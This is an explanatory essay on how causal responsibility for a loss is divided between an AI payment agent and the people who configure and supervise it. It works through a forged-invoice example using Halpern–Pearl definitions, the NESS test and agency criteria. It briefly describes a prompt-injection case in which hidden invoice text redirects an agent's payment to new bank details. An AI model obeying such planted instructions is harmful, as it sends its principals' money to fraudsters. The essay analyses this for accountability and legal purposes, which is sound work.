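# Dividing causal responsibility for an outcome between an AI system and the people who configure and supervise it

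## What is being divided, and the example used throughout

When a system that contains an AI model causes harm, people usually helped cause it too. Someone gave the model its goals and permissions, and often someone else could have stopped it. Dividing causal responsibility for the outcome means saying how much each party contributed to causing it. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of causation written in equations, and researchers have since built numerical measures of responsibility on it. For AI systems, these measures have to cover at least three parties. The *AI component* is the part of the system whose outputs or actions come from an AI model. A *configurer* is a person or organization that sets its goals, permissions or thresholds before it acts. A *supervisor* is a person who can approve, stop or override it while it acts.

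Suppose a small company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, pay its invoices. A fraudster emails a forged invoice for £900. The agent submits it for payment, the supervisor lets it through, and the company loses the money. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, describes a similar case, in which hidden text in an invoice instructs the agent to use new bank details and the owner never personally approves the payment. UK rules leave it unclear who should bear that loss. One route to a refund covers payments the customer did not consent to, but a bank can answer that the business authorised the agent to pay. The other covers customers whom a fraudster deceived, but it is unclear whether deceiving a customer's software counts.

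*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which presents a method for auditing accidents among AI agents and robots, lists four parties who want an answer after such a loss: the operator, who has to choose what to repair; the insurer, who has to price the damage; the regulator, who wants an explanation; and the vendor, whose product is under suspicion. One number is unlikely to serve them all. The operator wants to know which change would have prevented the loss, while the insurer wants a percentage.

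They also can't look the answer up. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. Even a complete log would cover only what happened, while causal responsibility also depends on what would have happened if one of the parties had acted differently.

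### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish several senses of "responsibility", following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A party is *causally* responsible for an outcome if it was a cause of it, even if it was neither the only cause nor the main one. *Moral* responsibility also requires that the party could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame further requires that it fell short of some duty or standard of care. *Legal* liability depends on the branch of law. In negligence, the defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused a harm within the scope of that duty.

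So being a cause is never enough for blame or liability. Porter and colleagues also hold that a party must be a cause to be blamed or held liable. This is slightly too strong for the law because under vicarious liability, which they mention, an employer pays for an employee's wrong. Somebody must have caused the harm, but it need not be the party that pays.

They assume that an AI system can be a cause but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, since no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act other than it does. The moral claim is open to dispute. The legal claim means that if a calculation attributes 40% of a loss to the AI system, nobody can collect that 40% from it. Some person or company has to take on that share, and a theory of causation doesn't settle which.

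The California statute reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California AB 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or entities. On its face, the statute would let a configurer use a causal calculation to argue that the supervisor was partly at fault, but not escape liability by pointing to the agent's autonomy. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes.

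The same causal facts can also lead to different results under different laws. In *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion piece for a privacy professionals' association, Zweifel-Keegan argues that US consumer protection liability extends to what a company's autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking law may not. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty in simulated incidents, keeping the causal facts fixed, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. Actual prosecutions can also be lopsided. Porter and colleagues cite the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, who alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures.

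Despite their names, the formal measures cover only causal responsibility. In *Responsibility and Blame*, which introduced the best known of them, Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent. They give the example of President Truman, who by their definitions was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed, which their definitions don't consider.

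### Contribution, share and control

Even within causal responsibility, "how much of it was the AI's doing?" can mean three different things.

It can mean the agent's *contribution* to this outcome, or how much its act mattered on this one occasion. Chockler and Halpern's *degree of responsibility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how close an event was to making the difference, measures contribution. Du and Chen use such degrees and warn that they "need not sum to one" across the parties. In the invoice case, the company would still have its £900 if the configurer had withheld payment rights, if the agent had rejected the invoice, or if the supervisor had stopped the payment. Each of the three made all the difference, so the supervisor's contribution does not reduce the configurer's.

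An insurer with £900 to recover needs something else, a *share*, meaning a party's portion of a total that is divided without remainder. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) works with shares. It splits the responsibility for one bad outcome between two exposures and a residual for background factors, and requires the parts to make up the whole:

background share = 1 − share of the first exposure − share of the second

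When the total is fixed, one party's share can rise only if another's falls. If three parties were each decisive, they could get a third each, or 50, 30 and 20 percent, or some other split. Choosing a split requires a rule, and the fact that each party was decisive doesn't provide one.

*Control* is the ability to determine whether an outcome happens, across the circumstances that might arise. Suppose one supervisor has time to check bank details and catches 95 of every 100 forged invoices, while another has only a few seconds for each invoice and catches 5. Both let this invoice pass, and either would have saved the money by stopping it. They contributed equally to this loss, but the first supervisor has far more control over losses of this kind.

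According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), people must have some control over a system and its results to be causally responsible for them, and they have less control as systems become more intelligent and harder to see into. This seems right as a minimum condition, but a supervisor's large contribution to one loss doesn't show that the supervisor had good control over the process.

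A party can also contribute to an outcome that no single party could have prevented. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) calls an agent actively responsible if it acts in a way that guarantees the outcome, and passively responsible if it allows the outcome while able to prevent it. If a group of men push something together, and any one of them could have stopped without changing the result, none of them is passively responsible, even though all of them contributed. The paper therefore adds a broader notion, contributive responsibility, under which at least one agent is responsible for any outcome that was not inevitable.

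### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Contribution and control, and any share of responsibility derived from them, depend on claims about what would have happened under different conditions. A *causal model* can be used to calculate what would have happened. It consists of variables and equations that give each variable's value from the values of its immediate causes.

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a gas grill. The gas knob has settings from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the gas level and the flame use the same scale. "Gas connected", "Igniter" and "Meat on" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). Three equations describe the grill:

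- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Four of the variables have no equation, because factors outside the model set them. These are *exogenous* variables, and an assignment of values to all four is a *context*. In the context where the gas is connected, the knob is on high, someone presses the igniter and the meat is on, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, a context determines every other value in the model.

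An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. To set the flame to low, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leave the other equations unchanged. The meat now comes out rare, but the knob stays at high, because a change made by intervention passes only from causes to effects. This result makes the sentence "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare" true in the model. A sentence about what would have followed from something that did not happen is a *counterfactual*.

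Unlike ordinary algebra, the equations work in only one direction. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, points out that a model that sets X to U + Y does not therefore set Y to X − U. Raising the flame cooks the meat, but cooking the meat some other way does not change the flame.

Halpern also separates general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about *actual causation*, such as that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year. Dividing a loss that has already occurred requires the second kind of claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, structural equation models are currently the most popular way to connect causation with counterfactuals. Identifying the actual causes requires a further test, applied to the model's equations together with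 what actually happened.

### The invoice example and its variants

The invoice case needs four variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- C: the configurer grants the agent payment rights
- A: the agent submits the forged invoice
- S: the supervisor lets it pass
- L: the money is lost

In the *basic case* the loss requires all three acts:

L = C and A and S

With ones and zeros, this is the same as L = C × A × S. In the context that occurred, C, A and S are all 1, so L = 1. Setting S to 0 gives L = 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, meaning the company would have kept its money if the supervisor had stopped the invoice. S = 1 stands for something the supervisor failed to do, but it works like any other event in the model. The behaviour of the fraudster, the bank and the email system is a constant background condition, much as oxygen is in the grill model.

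In the *two-approver case* a payment needs only one sign-off, from the agent or from a human clerk. Both sign. With H for the clerk's sign-off, and payment rights taken as given,

L = A or H

This is *overdetermination*, in which each of two events is enough on its own to produce the outcome. Halpern and Pearl compare the same two structures in *Causes and Explanations*, using a forest and two arsonists. If the fire needs both matches, removing the first prevents it. If one match is enough, the forest still burns without the first match if and only if the second arsonist drops his. A clerk under the "or" rule is also not a supervisor in the sense used here, because the clerk's refusal would not block a payment the agent had signed. Adding such a clerk gives the company another way to lose money without adding a check on the agent.

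The *backup case* involves the same two parties, but one gets there first. The agent and the clerk both submit the forged invoice, the agent's payment goes through, and the payment system rejects the clerk's as a duplicate. Had the agent not submitted, the clerk's payment would have gone through. This is *preemption*. Writing L = A or H would be true here as well, but it would lose the fact that only one payment left the account. Chockler and Halpern meet the same difficulty with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. A model with only the throws and the shattering cannot distinguish Suzy's rock arriving first from both arriving together, so they add variables for whose rock hits. The same repair works for payments, with PA for the agent's payment going through and PH for the clerk's:

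- PA = A
- PH = H and not PA
- L = PA or PH

With A = H = 1, the equations give PA = 1, PH = 0 and L = 1.

In the *many-copies case* the company runs n copies of the agent on the same inbox. The payment system pays an invoice once if at least one copy submits it, and all n copies submit the forgery:

L = C and (A1 or A2 or ... or An)

Intervening on these models gives the following results, assuming n is at least 2. "The person" is the supervisor in the basic case, the clerk in the two-approver and backup cases, and the configurer in the many-copies case.

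| Case | Agent (or one copy) does not act | The person does not act | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | money kept | money kept | money kept |
| Two-approver | money lost | money lost | money kept |
| Backup | money lost | money lost | money kept |
| Many copies | money lost | money kept | money kept |

The two-approver and backup rows are identical, though most people would say that in the backup case the agent's payment took the money and the clerk's did not. Counterfactuals about who acted can't distinguish the two cases, so any test that does must depend on which payment went through.

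Every entry in the table also describes a single context, the one in which everybody acted, but control depends on other contexts too. Suppose the clerk in the two-approver case signs only one forged invoice in ten. For the other nine, H = 0, so L = A, and whether the company loses its money depends only on the agent's sign-off. When both sign, withholding the agent's sign-off would change nothing.

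## Building the causal model: which variables, which alternatives, which agents

Writing L = C and A and S for the invoice case involved several choices that could reasonably have been different. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once it is made, the world determines which equations are correct. They imagine four experts explaining a serious traffic accident. The four could agree on every equation and still name different causes. A traffic engineer points to the road design, an educator to poor driver training, a sociologist to the pub near the highway, and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup.

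### Where the model starts

If an investigator starts at the agent's submission and takes its payment rights as given, the equation shrinks to L = A and S, and C becomes a background condition. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that under his and Pearl's definition only endogenous variables, those with an equation of their own, can be causes. (Strictly, C, A and S each need an equation in the full model, such as C = U, where U covers whatever led the configurer to grant the rights, but writers usually leave these out.) The configurer's decision has no equation in the smaller model, so no later calculation there can make it a cause.

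Starting at the deployment decision brings the configurer back. Starting at training adds the company that built the model. Let T = 1 if that company released the model without training it to distrust changed bank details, and assume the training would have worked:

- A = T
- L = C and A and S

Setting T to 0 gives A = 0 and L = 0, so each of four parties has now made the difference. Dividing the loss equally among the parties in the model would give the agent a half, a third or a quarter of it, depending only on where the model starts.

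A causal model can also start too far back in the history of an outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether a man's birth caused his death shortly before he turned 80. A variable for whether he died then or lived on has no value if he was never born, so they conclude that a model with that variable cannot make his birth a cause. Similarly, a variable for whether the agent submits or rejects the invoice has no value if the agent doesn't exist. An investigator using that variable can ask how the company trained the AI model, but not whether the AI model's existence caused the submission.

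### One action or a policy

S stands for one act, letting this invoice through. It could instead stand for the supervisor's general rule for handling invoices, and the answer might then be different. Suppose the supervisor's rule was to approve anything under £1,000, the likely alternative was to check every tenth invoice, and the forgery came third in the queue. Stopping this invoice would have saved the money, but following the alternative rule would not have, because the third invoice would still have gone through unchecked.

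Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, argues that the variables in a causal model should stand for actions rather than strategies. He writes that, by broad consensus, causes are events, omissions or properties of events, and a conditional strategy is none of these. In one of his examples, Jones poisons Smith, while Black stands ready to make Jones shoot Smith if the poisoning doesn't happen. Braham and van Hees's theory uses variables for strategies, so Smith dies if Jones poisons him or Black has adopted his plan. Black then counts as a cause of the death, although he never had to act. Similarly, suppose an agent pays an invoice that causes a loss, and a clerk's rule is to pay only the invoices that the agent has left unpaid. The clerk would count as a cause of the loss without having paid anything, because the rule was enough to ensure that the invoice was paid.

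Questions about control still need policies, since control covers many invoices. The investigator also has to decide who would have known of a change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes interventions made before the parties choose their policies, so that everyone can adapt, from interventions made afterwards. For example, an investigator who imagines a stricter supervisor has to say whether the configurer would have known, because a configurer who knew that the supervisor would check every invoice might have switched off the agent's own checks.

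### The comparison for each action

A = 0 has so far meant that the agent does not submit the invoice. But the investigator might want to know what someone else would have done in the agent's place. Suppose the forgery was good enough to fool a careful person:

| In place of the agent's choice | What happens to the forged invoice | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nobody submits it | kept |
| A competent clerk | the clerk submits it | lost |
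| A better model | the model spots the changed details and rejects it | kept |

Compared with the clerk, the agent made no difference. Tort law often makes a similar comparison with a "reasonable person". Halpern and Hitchcock also give the example of a seat belt that met the legal standard but broke under extreme forces. A court would blame the circumstances of the accident, not the belt. A vendor could likewise blame the circumstances if its agent had made every check the contract required.

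The choice of comparison is easy to abuse. If the investigator compares the agent with a better model and the supervisor with an average tired employee, the agent looks worse and the supervisor better, although the facts are the same. Anyone who uses different standards for the two should explain why.

A variable may also need more than two values. Halpern and Hitchcock describe soldiers who obey the higher-ranking officer when orders conflict. A model in which each officer either orders a march or gives no order cannot represent a conflict, so each officer's variable needs a third value for some other order. In the invoice case, let A = 2 mean that the agent submits the invoice with a warning about the bank details, and suppose the supervisor stops every invoice that carries a warning. Then S depends on A, which the two-valued model could not show. If A is set to 2, the supervisor stops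 the invoice and the money is saved, so the supervisor can now point out that the agent gave no warning.

### Failures to intervene

Letting an invoice pass is an omission. If omissions don't count as events, S drops out of the model, leaving L = C and A, and a supervisor's inattention can never be a cause of a loss. That can't be right, because the supervisor's job is to stop invoices that shouldn't go through.

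If every omission counts, there are too many causes. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom is responsible for a patient called Billy and forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated Billy too. To exclude them, Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are, with 0 the most normal:

- Rank 0: no doctor has Billy as a patient, and none treats him.
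- Rank 1: one doctor has Billy as a patient and treats him.
- Rank 2: one doctor has Billy as a patient, and nobody treats him.
- Rank 3: one doctor has Billy as a patient, and a different doctor treats him.

In the actual case, no doctor treated Billy. This case has rank 2, where lower ranks are more normal, and it can be compared only with alternatives that are at least as normal. Treatment by Billy's own doctor (rank 1) meets this condition and treatment by a colleague (rank 3) does not, so only his own doctor's failure to treat him is a cause.

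A similar ranking would exclude everyone else in the company who could have opened the payment queue. But it would put duties into the causal model, and the answer would then depend on which kind of norm the investigator uses. Halpern and Hitchcock list statistical norms, moral judgments, institutional policies and standards of proper functioning. The hurried supervisor, for example, catches only 5 of every 100 forged invoices. Missing the forgery counts as a cause if the job description sets what is normal, but not if frequency does, because stopping it would have been less normal than what happened. Judging by frequency would let supervisors escape causal responsibility by being reliably inattentive, which seems a good reason to judge them by their role. Halpern and Hitchcock also worry that normality gives the modeller too much freedom, since a suitable ranking can defeat any causal claim.

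### One variable for the AI or several

An AI agent usually consists of a language model and software that turns the model's text into actions. Let M = 1 if the language model proposes the payment, and X = 1 if the software carries out proposals without comparing the account number with the company's records. Then A = 1 only when M and X are both 1, and changing either would have saved the money. Splitting A this way adds whoever wrote the software to the causal model, and that may be a different company from the one that trained the language model. It may also change the shares of responsibility, as adding copies of the agent can.

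Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that adding a variable to a model can change what counts as a cause if the variable creates a new causal path, but not if it only adds a step to an existing one. For example, a variable for the hour the payment sat in a queue only adds a step, but one for the "details verified" message the software showed the supervisor adds a path from the AI component through the supervisor to the loss.

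Splitting the AI component can also hide what the whole system is doing. Kenton and colleagues examine a common machine learning design in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each will bring. The actor only follows the critic's advice, and the critic only tries to predict accurately. A seemingly reasonable diagram that treats the critic as the only agent wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent correctly shows that it is.

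### Agent or mechanism

A faulty valve can cause an outcome without deciding anything. Models from game theory therefore mark some variables as *decision variables*, whose values an agent chooses in pursuit of a goal. If the AI component is only a mechanism, it passes on the configurer's choice, and its contribution arguably belongs to the configurer. If it makes decisions, the configurer can argue that part of what happened was not their choice.

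Kenton and colleagues propose a criterion: an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They illustrate it with a mouse on three squares of ice. The mouse starts in the middle and goes left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The chance of getting the cheese is

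- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

so the mouse goes right. If the experimenter changes 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the two numbers swap and the mouse starts going left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it would not adapt if the pipe got wider, so the rock is not an agent.

In outline, the test has three steps:

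1. Change how the action's effects come about, in a way the system can find out about.
2. See whether its policy changes.
3. Cut the action off from its effects and repeat. If the policy still changes, the system was not responding to what its action does, and the action is not a decision.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where the causal model starts. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would keep working as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because it no longer changes after training.

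On Beckers's account, moral responsibility requires control, causation and a condition about what the agent believed. Philosophers usually connect control with free will, but for current AI systems he uses a more mundane notion, on which an AI controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program. This is control over the AI's own action, not over whether the outcome happens. He assumes that the control condition always holds, so whether an AI is responsible depends on the other two.

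Consider an agent with exact instructions: submit every invoice that bears a listed supplier's name, and check nothing else. Tell it that such invoices now pay a thief. If it does as instructed, it still submits them. New instructions would change its policy, but they would do so even if submitting had no effect, so the agent fails step 3. The configurer, on hearing about the thief, would presumably rewrite the instructions. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, then, the configurer made the decision and the agent was a mechanism. (If the model refused to pay the thief, it would be an agent after all, whatever its instructions.)

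Under Beckers's assumption, the same agent controlled the submission, because its program ran correctly. He discusses a gang whose members all shoot a victim on their leader's orders, each shot being enough to kill. Excusing the members because they obeyed seems wrong, and his definition counts them as causes. But gang members can refuse, which Porter and colleagues assume an AI system cannot do, and this weakens the comparison. They also point out that machine learning systems often pursue goals without explicit instructions for reaching them. This makes it hard to define correct operation, particularly when hidden text in an invoice has steered the model.

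Now suppose the agent is given only a goal, to keep suppliers paid on time. If it learns that invoices with changed bank details pay a thief, it should hold them back, because paying a thief leaves the supplier unpaid. If it also learns that its submissions are only a drill and pay nobody, the news about the thief should no longer affect what it does. An agent that behaves this way passes the test and should have a decision variable in the model. The configurer remains in the model as the one who chose the goal. If that goal had been to empty the inbox by five o'clock, the news would not change the agent's behavior, since paying a thief empties the inbox just as well. The agent would then be making decisions about the inbox, with the loss as a side effect.

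Beckers's assumption gives the same answer for the agent with exact instructions and the agent with a goal. It is a convenient way to include an AI system in the calculation, but it cannot help divide responsibility for an outcome between the AI component and its configurer. Kenton and colleagues' criterion can, though it has its own problems.

An investigator has to decide what counts as a change of policy. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, yet the model may act differently when its prompt describes different consequences. This could be treated as a new policy or as the same policy with a new input. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such questions have no answer until someone chooses a frame of reference, which includes the system's boundary and the changes that count as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing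 Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. That is a serious objection to a theory of agency, but an investigator can accept it and state which frame was used.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that when a human and a machine share a goal, their procedure wrongly assigns both sets of decisions to a single agent. For example, it would merge a configurer and an AI agent who both want suppliers paid on time. This is a more awkward problem for dividing responsibility, because the procedure can show that a decision was made but cannot always identify who made it.

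The criterion also gives only a yes or a no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a graded measure, which compares how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour with how well random choice does. With two options, a mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. But the measure uses only observed behaviour, so it cannot distinguish an agent pursuing the goal from one following exact instructions. A fixed rule that always led to the cheese would also score 0.69.

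### Recording and varying the choices

Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, commented under zac_kenton's post about the paper that its main value is conceptual and that practical algorithms are almost irrelevant. But an investigator can often run the paper's test on a software agent by copying the agent, telling the copy that its actions now have different effects, and comparing how the two behave. The result belongs in the record with the model version and the prompt.

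The record should list each variable's possible values and describe how someone could measure and set the variable, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a requirement for any causal model. The values should cover every possibility without overlapping. The variables should also be logically independent. "The agent submits" and "the agent submits without checking" cannot both be variables, because no intervention can make the first false and the second true.

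The investigator should fix a main model before calculating anything, and ask the vendor and the company which modelling choices they dispute. Halpern observes that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model. The investigator should then change one choice at a time, provided the records allow the counterfactuals to be worked out. With three starting points, acts or policies, three comparisons, omissions included or excluded, and one or two variables for the AI component, there are 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations. A few will make no sense, and a computer can run the rest.

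Modelers also have to decide when to stop adding variables. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that there is strong reason to accept a model once further variables no longer change the answer, but that point may never come. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) proves that an event can alternate endlessly between being a cause and not being one as variables are added, even if the relations among the old variables stay the same. This requires the new variables to take abnormal values. Once the definition of causation takes normality into account, adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause but not the reverse. If the answer keeps changing, that is therefore a reason to check whether an added variable takes an abnormal value.

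It is more useful to report which modeling choice changes the answer than to count the models in which the supervisor is a cause. If the supervisor is a cause in 50 of the 72 models, that does not make it 69% likely that the supervisor was a cause, because nobody drew the models at random. If the supervisor is a cause in every model that counts omissions and in none of the others, the parties disagree about whether to count omissions, and more evidence about the invoice will not settle that.

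## Testing whether each party was a cause

Once an investigator has a model, they need a test to identify which of its events caused the loss. The available tests give the same answer in the basic case and different answers in most others. Writing them down takes only one piece of notation. The expression [X ← 0] L = 0 means that if someone had set X to 0, L would have been 0, with every other variable following its equation in the actual context.

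### The but-for test

The *but-for test* counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In symbols, X = x is a but-for cause of L = 1 if both happened and [X ← x′] L = 0 for some other value x′. Halpern calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases.

The earlier table of interventions shows which parties were causes. In the basic case, the configurer, the agent and the supervisor all are. In the two-approver and backup cases, no party is, even though the agent's payment took the £900 in the backup case. In the many-copies case, only the configurer is. Under this test, a vendor could keep its agent from counting as a cause by running a second copy of it.

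Much of the later work concerns what an investigator may leave out when testing whether a party was a cause. If the clerk's sign-off hides the effect of the agent's, the investigator can suppose that the clerk didn't sign (H = 0). The company then loses its money if the agent signs and keeps it if the agent doesn't, so the agent's sign-off makes the difference. But an investigator could equally suppose that the agent didn't act in the backup case, and then the clerk would count as a cause even though the system rejected the clerk's payment.

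### Halpern and Pearl's definitions

A *contingency* is a hypothetical setting of variables other than the suspected cause, under which the investigator repeats the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl's definition limits which contingencies the investigator may use. They published the original version in 2001 and an updated one in 2005, and Halpern published a modified version in 2015. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), their definition, in these versions, remains the most influential account of actual causation.

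All three versions require that the suspected cause and the outcome both happened. They also allow a cause to consist of several events, but it must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of those events passes the test. Otherwise, the agent's submission combined with an unrelated action by the supervisor would count as a cause.

In the original version, the investigator divides the variables that have equations into two groups. Z contains the suspected cause X and whatever carries its effect to the outcome, and W contains the rest. X = x is a cause if there are values x′ and w that meet two conditions:

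- *Dependence:* [X ← x′, W ← w] L = 0.
- *Sufficiency:* [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] L = 1 for every selection Z′ of variables from Z, where z* stands for their actual values.

The dependence condition applies the but-for test within a contingency. The sufficiency condition requires that the suspected cause still brings about the loss in the same contingency, even if the investigator returns any of the variables on the causal path to the loss to their actual values.

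In the two-approver case, the agent's sign-off is a cause because, with H in W and set to 0, L is 0 when A is 0 and L is 1 when A is 1. The clerk's sign-off is a cause by the same argument. Neither party could have saved the money alone, so a party's action can be a cause in this sense even if that party had no control over the outcome.

### Why the clerk in the backup case is not a cause

The backup model has two variables for whose payment went through: PA = A, and PH = (H and not PA). L is then (PA or PH). In the actual case, PA was 1 and PH was 0. The agent passes the test as before, with H set to 0.

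For the clerk, the natural contingency is A = 0, where H = 0 gives L = 0, so dependence holds. Sufficiency requires that H = 1 still gives L = 1 when the investigator returns PH to its actual value of 0. But with A = 0 and PH = 0, no payment goes through and L = 0, so the clerk fails the test. No other contingency changes this result, because the clerk can affect the loss only through PH, and the clerk's payment did not go through. Chockler and Halpern use the same argument to show that Billy, whose rock never hit the bottle, did not cause it to shatter.

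If the investigator leaves out PA and PH and writes L = A or H, the clerk counts as a cause again. Halpern compares the extra variables to evidence in a murder trial. To show that one gunman's bullet killed the victim, the prosecution points to something that would have been different if the other gunman's bullet had done so, such as which side the bullet entered from. The payment log is the equivalent evidence in this case.

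Adding a variable can also clear someone who shouldn't be cleared. In the two-approver case, a lawyer for the clerk could add a variable K for "only the clerk signed" (K = H and not A) and write L = A or K. The money still goes in the same circumstances, but the clerk is no longer a cause. Halpern gets this result in a forest fire example and regards it as desirable, since someone who includes that variable is interested in whether the fire was due to one source in particular. In a dispute over money, however, it encourages lawyers to add whichever variable helps their client. An investigator should accept a variable like K only if the payment system handled the two sign-offs differently.

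### The updated and modified versions

A second story shows why Halpern and Pearl changed the original. An AI drafts an order for parts that nobody needs. The operator, who is the supervisor here, can send the day's orders or discard them, and discards them. That evening a program repeats last month's order, which wastes the same money. Let D = 1 if the AI writes the draft, O = 1 if the operator presses "send", and F = 1 if the program places its order:

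L = (D and O) or F

Suppose for now that the program runs every evening regardless. In fact D = 1, O = 0 and F = 1. Under the original version the draft is a cause, because in the contingency O = 1 and F = 0 the loss depends on it. Yet nobody sent the draft. (Hopkins and Pearl found this problem using a prisoner and two gunmen, one of whom has a gun that someone else loaded and never fires it.)

The updated version strengthens sufficiency by requiring it to hold even when the investigator applies only part of the contingency, whichever part that is. Setting F to 0 and leaving O at its actual value of 0 gives L = (1 and 0) or 0 = 0, so the draft fails this test.

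The updated version still counts too many things as causes. Halpern reports an example from Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and only A's 17 voters count as causes of the victory. If a third candidate, C, is added to the ballot and gets no votes, B's voters count as causes too. This is because, in a contingency where eight of A's voters switch to C, A has 9 votes, B has 2 and C has 8, so one of B's voters could force a tie by also switching to C.

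Halpern's modified version allows only contingencies that freeze variables at the values they actually had. X = x is a cause if, for some set of variables W with actual values w* and some x′,

[X ← x′, W ← w*] L = 0

This test needs no separate sufficiency condition, because if X keeps its actual value, freezing other variables at their actual values doesn't change the outcome. In the backup case, if the investigator freezes PH at 0 and sets A to 0, neither payment goes through, so the agent is a cause. If the investigator changes the clerk's action instead, PA stays at 1 whichever variables are frozen, so the loss still happens and the clerk is not a cause.

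In the two-approver case, neither sign-off passes alone, since the investigator may no longer suppose that the other was absent. The pair passes because removing both sign-offs prevents the loss: [A ← 0, H ← 0] L = 0. The two sign-offs together are therefore the cause, and each is *part of a cause*. Likewise, in the many-copies case, the n copies together are a cause and each copy is part of it, while the configurer remains a cause alone. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both earlier ones. He also points out that the stricter wording has the advantage of distinguishing a loss that needed one sign-off from a loss that needed two, whereas under the earlier versions, both parties are causes in either case.

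The stricter wording does not always match how the law treats causes. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified version, only A is a cause. Under the earlier versions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100. According to Halpern, the law would typically count B as a contributing cause. It would be strange for B's status to depend on which other amounts A could have dumped.

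### NESS and CNESS

Richard Wright's *NESS test*, a rival test from law, counts an event as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that the event was enough for the outcome when combined with other things that actually happened, and those other things were not enough without it. The test doesn't require imagining what would have happened if a party had been absent. In the two-approver case, the agent's sign-off and the clerk's are each sufficient alone, so both are causes.

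Halpern objects that Wright never defines "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for Pamela's death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition doesn't make the set of conditions any more sufficient, since Pamela dies either way.

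Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, supplies the missing definition using causal models. A set of events is sufficient for an event Y = y if it guarantees Y = y however the investigator sets all the other variables in the model. X = x *directly* NESS-causes Y = y if some events W = w also happened such that

- X = x and W = w together are sufficient for Y = y, and
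- W = w alone is not.

An event NESS-causes an outcome if a chain of direct causes leads from the event to the outcome. In the backup case, this requirement rules out the clerk's submission as a cause of the loss. The agent's submission directly causes PA = 1, which directly causes the loss. The clerk's submission causes nothing, because the clerk's payment never went through and PA = 1 is enough to explain why.

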